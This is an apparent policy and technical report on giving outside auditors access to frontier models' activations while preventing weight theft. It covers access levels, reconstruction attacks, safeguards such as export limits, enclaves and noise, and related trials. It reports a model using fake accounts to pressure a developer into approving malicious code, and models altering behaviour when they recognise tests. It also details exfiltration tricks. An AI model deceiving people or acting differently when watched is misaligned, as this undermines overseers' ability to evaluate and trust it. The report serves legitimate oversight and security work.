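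An auditor who has the weights file can invent a method halfway through the audit and try it without asking the developer, and can test the same model years later. Other arrangements can't fully match either advantage. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access to one version matters for independent replication, because it stops developers from reporting only their best results. Without the file, the auditor would have to rely on the developer to keep an old version available.

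### What the proposed access levels include

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for outside evaluations. Each combines access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

| Level | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, full reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, responses of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
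| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning with any objective | More than 20 business days |

They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies and AL3 experimental. The levels are ordered by how much an evaluator can learn about the model, not by how much of the weights an interface reveals. Steering with text output needs AL3, which also covers exporting the inputs and outputs of every layer, although steering reveals far less about the weights. There is no separate level for reading the residual stream at a few layers, which many audits of test awareness need.

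Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but define them differently. Their AL2 includes some activations, and their AL3 includes the weights themselves, which the original AL3 does not. In a contract, "AL3 access" could therefore mean anything from observing the model on the developer's servers to possessing the weight file.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors use more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

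More activations don't automatically raise an audit's assurance level, because an auditor who receives vectors from a developer's server still has to trust that they came from the deployed model. A weights file has the same problem, since the company could hand over a different version. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have access to governance records, computing use and staff interviews as well as model internals.

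### The argument over security

Developers have good reasons for caution. Hurel and colleagues report that companies' main concerns include leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering, and that these concerns have led them to restrict access. Their report, for the security think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and was supported by Google. Charnock and colleagues add that secure access takes staff time, and that an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another.

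For model theft, the RUSI report rates querying as a medium risk, reading internals as high and writing to internals as medium. It presents these ratings as indicative, and they are too broad to decide a particular request. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and the report bases the high rating on direct theft of the weights, so the rating doesn't show that reading a few stream vectors is a high risk.

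The report also describes write access to a model's internals as the riskiest kind overall, mainly because an attacker could insert hidden behaviour or remove safety controls. That concern applies to changes in the weights, which persist and affect later users. Someone who steers a model by changing its activations might still obtain dangerous answers, but those changes disappear when the run ends.

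Auditors mostly accept that deeper access is riskier but argue that companies can manage the risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. Apollo Research says deeper access is compatible with protecting intellectual property, for example in isolated evaluation environments, but leaves the technical details to future research. Charnock and colleagues propose a mix of technical, legal and physical safeguards.

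Other industries show that confidentiality agreements can work with outsiders who have a reputation to protect. But a contract doesn't bind a thief who breaks into the auditor's systems, and a stolen copy of a model remains usable for as long as the model is worth running. The auditors' case is therefore strongest for probes, steering and fine-tuning that run on the developer's servers, and weakest for complete raw export. Most of the methods auditors ask for can run on those servers, so the two sides disagree less than the argument over "white-box access" suggests.

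### What outside evaluators received in 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluators had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how they worked. This went beyond ordinary access, but it covered the filters around a model rather than the model itself. In May, Apollo was still asking for access to activations to become a new minimum standard.

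The clearest accounts from the autumn concern Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator of AI capabilities, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. It had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days, half of what the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations (METR, 2026). It also interviewed a member of staff and received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic cites METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, METR (2026) again reports having API access and some information from the company.

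METR received much more information for a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Anthropic could remove sensitive details from a written report before publication, but it would not be able to remove them from raw activations already on an evaluator's computers.

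Access also varied between releases. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had no part in testing that model before release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows in its contents that the system card for Mythos 5.2 does have a section on AISI testing. Hosting the model protects the weights, but it also lets the developer decide on access again for each release, so the evaluator depends on the company it is evaluating.

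These accounts describe prompts, answers, visible reasoning and company information, but no confirmed case of an outside evaluator receiving raw activations from a leading closed model. It may still have happened, because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the public rarely sees the terms of such agreements. The position at OpenAI and Google in late 2026 is less clear than at Anthropic.

Anthropic's own staff do study activations. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored how much recognising a test had shaped the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold for a substantive effect, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and criticises the company for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.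 Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access as internal ones, which would let them make that estimate.

During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or recognition of the test. AISI could investigate by repeating the test while suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness. It would need only an endpoint that lets it steer the model's activations and returns text.

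## Limiting what activation access gives away

To reconstruct a layer, someone has to see its inputs and outputs, collect enough varied records of them, solve for the weights and take the result away. Safeguards can interfere with any of these steps, but they usually hinder the audit too, and some hinder an honest auditor more than someone trying to steal the weights.

### Fewer observation points

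The simplest safeguard is to show the auditor only the residual stream at a few separated middle layers. The auditor then never sees both the input and the output of any one linear layer, and so can't use regression to recover its weights. Probes and steering work almost as well as before because they use the residual stream, but the auditor can no longer trace an answer through individual heads and neurons.

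vLLM-Lens, an interpretability tool from AISI, already works this way. Its announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, lists the exclusive focus on the residual stream as a limitation, though it is an advantage for security. The user names the layers to record in each request, so a developer would have to enforce a list of permitted layers on the server.

Layers that are far apart are safer to expose than neighbouring ones. In Llama 3 70B, a million tokens give 8.2 billion numbers at each recorded layer. One block has 856 million weights, so recording the residual stream before and after it gives almost ten equations per weight. Fitting the weights is hard because the block isn't linear, but the data may still be enough to determine them. With ten blocks between the recorded layers, the same tokens give slightly fewer equations than weights.

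Restricting auditors to certain layers fails if they each get different layers and pool their records. The developer should therefore keep one list of permitted layers for the model rather than a separate list for each auditor.

### Running the analysis beside the model

Remote tools send the auditor's code to the model instead of sending activations to the auditor. With nnsight, an open-source library, a researcher writes Python code that reads or changes activations in a model hosted elsewhere. The server runs the code while the model processes the prompt, then returns the values the researcher marked for saving. The researcher needs neither the weights nor a powerful computer.

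Remote execution alone doesn't keep activations on the server, because the researcher can mark a whole activation vector for saving. vLLM-Lens has the same weakness. According to its package page, *vLLM-lens*, the tool sends the recorded vectors back to the client along with the model's reply, so an auditor who runs the client script on their own computer receives the raw activations. If the developer runs the script on its own servers instead, only the probe's scores have to leave those servers.

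If the server returns only results, auditors can't export the activation records. An auditor could still run a regression on the server to recover weights, but the weights would be too large to get out as scores. But auditors also can't explore the data freely, and the developer may see their prompts and code. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or results if they don't have privacy.

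The safeguard fails when a result exposes raw activation data. For example, a simple deception probe is the average activation on deceptive replies minus the average on honest ones. If the auditor supplies only one token of each kind, the probe is the difference between two raw activation vectors. Requiring at least 100 examples doesn't prevent this, because an auditor who gets the average of 101 vectors and the average of 100 of them can multiply each average by its count and subtract to recover the remaining vector. The developer should either keep trained probes on the server or count each one as an exported vector.

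A fixed format for results limits such tricks even if nobody recognises them. Google describes such a filter for software running in a protected environment. It removes any metric whose name the operators haven't declared in advance and restricts the values a metric's labels can take. Similarly, a probe score with 100 permitted values carries less than 7 bits, however it was calculated.

### Limits on the total export

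An export limit caps the number of equations an auditor can collect, or the number of solved weights they can take away. It works only if it applies to the combined total across all sessions and auditors. Ten auditors with 14 GB each could together take 140 GB, slightly more than the 137 GB that the blocks of Llama 3 70B occupy. The count should also continue when the developer releases a fine-tuned version of the same model.

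The drawback is that auditors share a budget, so a large study could use up what a later auditor needs. A developer could also cite the limit to refuse an unwelcome request. An independent record-keeper would reduce that risk.

A limit fails if some data isn't counted, such as error messages, debugging logs or files that an auditor collects in person. The limit must also be much lower for a model fine-tuned from a public one, because a thief needs only the difference between their weights.

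### Rounding and added noise

A developer could add random noise to the recorded activations. Suppose it adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each recorded output of a linear layer. If the inputs have a spread of *s* per token in some direction, the error in the weights along that direction after *n* tokens is about

σ / (*s*√*n*)

The table takes noise as large as the outputs themselves (σ = 1), inputs with a spread of 1 and typical weights of 0.016.

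| Tokens | Error in the weights | Share of a typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 20% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 6% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.6% |

To keep the error as large as the weights after a million tokens, the noise would need a standard deviation of 16.

Noise strong enough to prevent reconstruction would also ruin the audit. Suppose a probe's average scores for honest and deceptive replies are 4 units apart, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies 98% of replies correctly. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the stream lowers this to 92%, and a standard deviation of 16 lowers it to 55%, barely better than guessing. The auditor can average over the tokens in a reply, but a reply may have only a few hundred. The regression used to reconstruct the weights averages over every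 token in the audit, so it tolerates far more noise than a probe does.

Noise in the inputs shrinks the estimated weights instead of averaging out, but an auditor who knows its size τ can correct for it. With independent noise *N*, the average of the matrix used in the regression is

(*X* + *N*)ᵀ(*X* + *N*) ≈ *X*ᵀ*X* + *n*τ²*I*

so the auditor subtracts *n*τ²*I*. This works well in directions where the inputs vary more than the noise does. Elsewhere, it means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which takes far more tokens to do accurately.

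Reusing noise weakens the protection. A constant offset ends up in the attacker's estimate of the bias, and Saini and colleagues showed in their attack on Llama 3 8B that an attacker can identify the directions occupied by noise made from a small, fixed set of vectors. Rounding errors mostly behave like independent noise when the prompts vary. Developers can round records to save space, but they shouldn't count rounding as a safeguard.

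### Shuffling

Shuffling the entries of each activation vector into a new random order blocks simple regression, but Li and colleagues still recovered GPT-2 from shuffled records. Shuffling also makes the records useless for most audits, because a probe multiplies the entry at each position by a fixed weight and works only if the order stays the same.

If all records used the same secret order, probes would work again, but so would regression, which would recover an equivalent copy of the weights with its rows and columns in that order.

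### Keeping part of each matrix secret

SLIP, the method Refael and colleagues designed for running a model on an untrusted device, hides a small but important part of selected weight matrices. It uses the singular value decomposition to write a matrix as a sum of simple components:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

A trusted server keeps the *k* largest components, and the device gets the rest. For every token, the device does most of the multiplication and the server adds the missing part.

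The server also hides the layer's input by adding a random mask. For example, a layer's single weight of 5 might be split into an exposed 3 and a secret 2, with all arithmetic modulo 101. For an input of 7 and a mask of 90, the server sends 97. The device multiplies by 3 and returns 291, which is 89 modulo 101. The server subtracts 3 × 90, or 68 modulo 101, and gets 21, the exposed part's true output. It then adds 2 × 7 to get 35. The device sees only 97, and the random mask makes every number from 0 to 100 equally likely to be sent, whatever the input.

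Refael and colleagues found that removing fewer than ten of the largest components from certain layers in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands in each of three models. Ten rounds of fine-tuning on a public dataset didn't restore the exposed part of the Phi-2 model when the device did 92% to 97.5% of the computation. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a thief could use more data or a different training method.

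Jain and colleagues prove that the masked messages reveal nothing extra to a device that follows the rules, but they assume that the split itself is "safe", meaning the exposed part helps an attacker no more than ordinary queries to the model would.

A small example shows why this assumption is risky. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first entry of its input by 5 and the second by 1. If the server keeps the largest component secret, the exposed matrix multiplies the first entry by 0 and the second by 1. The zero shows where the secret component acts, so an attacker can recover the 5 from one true input and its output. Refael and colleagues describe an attack on a single secret component and therefore require at least two secret components.

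Keeping more components secret gives limited extra protection. If a square matrix has *k* secret components and all its components are non-zero, the exposed part has no effect in exactly the *k* input and *k* output directions that the secret part uses. Anyone who has the exposed part in exact numbers can find those directions, which leaves only *k*² numbers unknown. With ten secret components, that is 100 numbers, and ten suitable records of the true input and output are enough to determine them.

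SLIP is designed to keep such records from the device, but its published procedure doesn't always do so. If a split layer is between two unsplit layers, the device computes the split layer's input and receives its unmasked output.

A more basic problem for audits is that SLIP's masked activations are random numbers, so a probe can't learn anything from them. If the developer exports the raw activations to the auditor instead, SLIP no longer protects the secret components. It may still be useful for running a model on a customer's hardware.

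### Supervised work on site

An auditor can work with complete activations in a clean room, which Brundage and colleagues define as an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information. The auditor could still reconstruct the weights there but could not take them away. A clean room is the best arrangement for an auditor who needs to trace an answer through individual heads and neurons.

It also requires travel and staff time, and it takes away some of the auditor's independence, since supervisors may see the tests. Brundage and colleagues also describe clean teams, whose members can see confidential information but are kept out of competitive decisions. A clean team at the developer could supervise an audit without passing the prompts to those who train the model.

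*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, and describes assessments with such access as underdeveloped.

Supervision fails if someone leaves with an unchecked drive or file. A supervisor is also unlikely to recognise a reconstruction by watching the screen, because training a linear probe and solving for a weight matrix can use the same line of code. Using a computer without a network connection and checking every outgoing file is more reliable than supervision.

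### Contracts

A contract can deter an auditor with a reputation to protect from reconstructing the weights, although it doesn't technically block any step. A ban on "copying the weights" is too narrow, so the contract should also forbid estimating weights from activations and combining records with those of other auditors. It should require the auditor to store raw activations as securely as a weights file, delete them by a fixed date and report any theft.

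Contracts take time to negotiate but otherwise barely hinder the audit. However, they don't stop thieves, and breaches are hard to detect. Google DeepMind takes a similar view of contracts that protect evaluators' prompts from developers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe technical safeguards as a major step beyond contracts and promises not to log prompts in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

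### Confidential computing with a controlled interface

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper listed for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, combines several of these measures in one design. It has three parts:

- confidential computing, which encrypts data and weights while the computer uses them
- a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", through which the auditor requests measurements without seeing the raw parameters
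- a governed export system, which limits how much an auditor could extract

The protected area of memory is called an enclave. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running there, so both sides can check the software before sending their data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on current hardware the protection covers the processor, the GPU memory and the links between them.

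The enclave protects the weights file from the auditor and the tests from the developer, but the interface and the export system have to limit what the approved results reveal. The paper's abstract says that the export system bounds the risk, but the abstract gives no limit in bytes or tokens. It describes confidential computing as ready for use and the interface as a design that still needs building and testing.

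Confidential computing can fail too. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still recommends it as an additional layer of defence.

### The trial on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a similar architecture and tested part of it. Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform used in the test, published an account of the results. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an interface for recording activations, steering the model, studying which experts process each token, and calculating gradients with respect to the input. Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on access and export.

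The trial ran vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing added 33% to 38% to the running time. Their breakdown lists 33.4% for GLM-5.1, while the 38% figure and the times in seconds seem to come from another model.

| Setup | Without confidential computing | With it | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
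|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in its slower mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the extra time comes from the way vLLM-Lens records activations. vLLM normally stores the sequence of GPU instructions for a token and replays it with a single command. vLLM-Lens switches replay off because it would skip the code that vLLM-Lens runs at each recorded layer. The CPU then sends hundreds of separate instructions per token over an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching replay off only for the recorded layers.

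The percentages leave out the time added by the slower mode itself. In the table, vLLM-Lens with confidential computing takes almost five times as long as ordinary vLLM without it. The slowdown depends on the workload. The tool's developers found vLLM-Lens only about 20% slower than ordinary vLLM when generating 1,000 replies with a smaller model. Most audits could tolerate either slowdown.

OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the page for a November event in Brussels, gives a lower figure of 5% to 7% for a 744-billion-parameter model. That matches the trial's figure for ordinary inference, not its figure for recording activations with vLLM-Lens. The trial's published figures measure speed, not whether someone could reconstruct the model from the permitted results.

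### The double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which neither the company nor the evaluators saw the other's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unused prompts from a private safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. The model processed the prompts in an enclave on Google's cloud, managed by OpenMined's PySyft software.

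The evaluators received only the model's replies, which AVERI's staff decrypted and assessed, and overall scores. The report doesn't describe any recording of activations. The evaluation shows that a developer will put a proprietary model in an enclave for outsiders to test, but it doesn't test the safeguards that access to activations would need.

PySyft's approval process could be useful for such access. Each side uploads its code, and the enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved the code. If one side hides part of its code, the software checks that the hidden part calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out. That check wouldn't be enough for activations, because hidden code could use approved functions to encode a stream vector in the digits of a score. A developer who lets auditors hide their code therefore needs to strictly limit the size and format of the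 results.

The evaluation also required some trust in Google. The engineers couldn't replace all of Google's proprietary software with code that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also sign and verify the enclave's software report. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing cost.

An earlier trial by AISI and Anthropic used GPT-2 and a public biology dataset, and either side could veto any computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave. The technology has moved from a public model to a private one in two years, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes a gap between the secure systems that are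 possible and those developers have deployed.

### A decision on deception probes at three layers

Suppose an auditor wants to train probes that detect deception in a private model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B. The auditor has 600 conversations for training and 400 for testing, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and asks for the residual stream at three layers. Exporting the raw activations would produce up to about 3.1 million vectors, or 50 GB.

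The developer can grant the request without exporting any vectors. The limits in the table are judgements based on the calculations above, since there is no published standard.

| Setting | Decision |
|---|---|
| Observation points | Residual stream after blocks 30, 40 and 50, read-only |
| Where probes run | On the developer's servers, or in an enclave if the tests are secret |
| What the auditor chooses | Prompts, labels, layer, token positions and type of probe |
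| What comes back | The model's replies, accuracy figures, and probe scores with 100 permitted values |
| What stays on the server | Activations and the probes' weights |
| Limit for this audit | 10 MB of scores and figures |
| Limit for the model, over all auditors | 1 GB, or 100 MB if it is fine-tuned from a public model |

The three layers are ten blocks apart and avoid both ends of the model. Activations near the start would reveal the embedding table, and those near the end, combined with logits, would reveal the unembedding matrix. If another layer turns out to be better, the auditor can ask the developer to move an observation point. The new layer is then added to the model's permanent list, and the old one stays on it because records from that layer may still exist.

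Scores for every token let the auditor see where in a reply the probe detects deception. Three probes on the 400 test conversations give 1.2 million scores, or about 1.1 MB at 7 bits each. The 10 MB limit allows about nine complete rounds, and far more if most rounds return one score per conversation. Running the probes takes little compute. The vLLM-Lens developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples with the 745-billion-parameter GLM 5 in under six minutes on 20 H100 GPUs.

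The limit also guards against misuse of the probes. An auditor who used 8,192 different probes to read out whole stream vectors would get only about 1,400 vectors, at low precision, before reaching 10 MB. Solving for a matrix that reads from the stream requires at least 8,192 vectors and the matrix's outputs, which the interface never records. Many auditors could together collect more than 8,192 vectors within the 1 GB limit, but they would still lack those outputs.

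The auditor mainly loses the freedom to examine individual activations when a probe fails. They could examine them on site, or request one average vector per conversation and layer, which comes to 49 MB for all 1,000 conversations. Those 49 MB exceed the audit's limit, so the request would need separate approval and should count towards the model's total.

Before opening the interface, the developer should have a test team attack the same settings on an open-weight model of similar design. Llama 3 8B is a cheap place to start, with the limits cut to a tenth because its blocks have about a tenth as many weights. Llama 3 70B can follow. The test has five steps:

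1. Give the team complete records of every linear layer and confirm that they can build a working copy. If they can't, a later failure could simply mean that they lack the skill.
2. Apply the proposed settings, with observation points at the same relative depths. Give the team several accounts and let them pool what they collect.
3. Ask them to hide activations in permitted results, for example by choosing labels so that a probe's scores reveal a stream vector. Check that the export count includes everything they get out.
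4. Compare their best copy with one trained only on the model's text replies. Measure the copies' perplexity on new text, and compare products of their weight matrices with the originals so that equivalent copies count as successes. Access to the probes should give no measurable advantage.
5. Raise the export limit tenfold at a time, then add observation points, until the copy improves. Set the real limit far below that level.

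A pass shows only that the methods this team tried did not work, so the developer should keep the byte limit even if the attacks recover nothing. The test needs repeating whenever the interface changes, because one new observation point may expose the input or output that auditors were missing for a layer they had already partly recorded.
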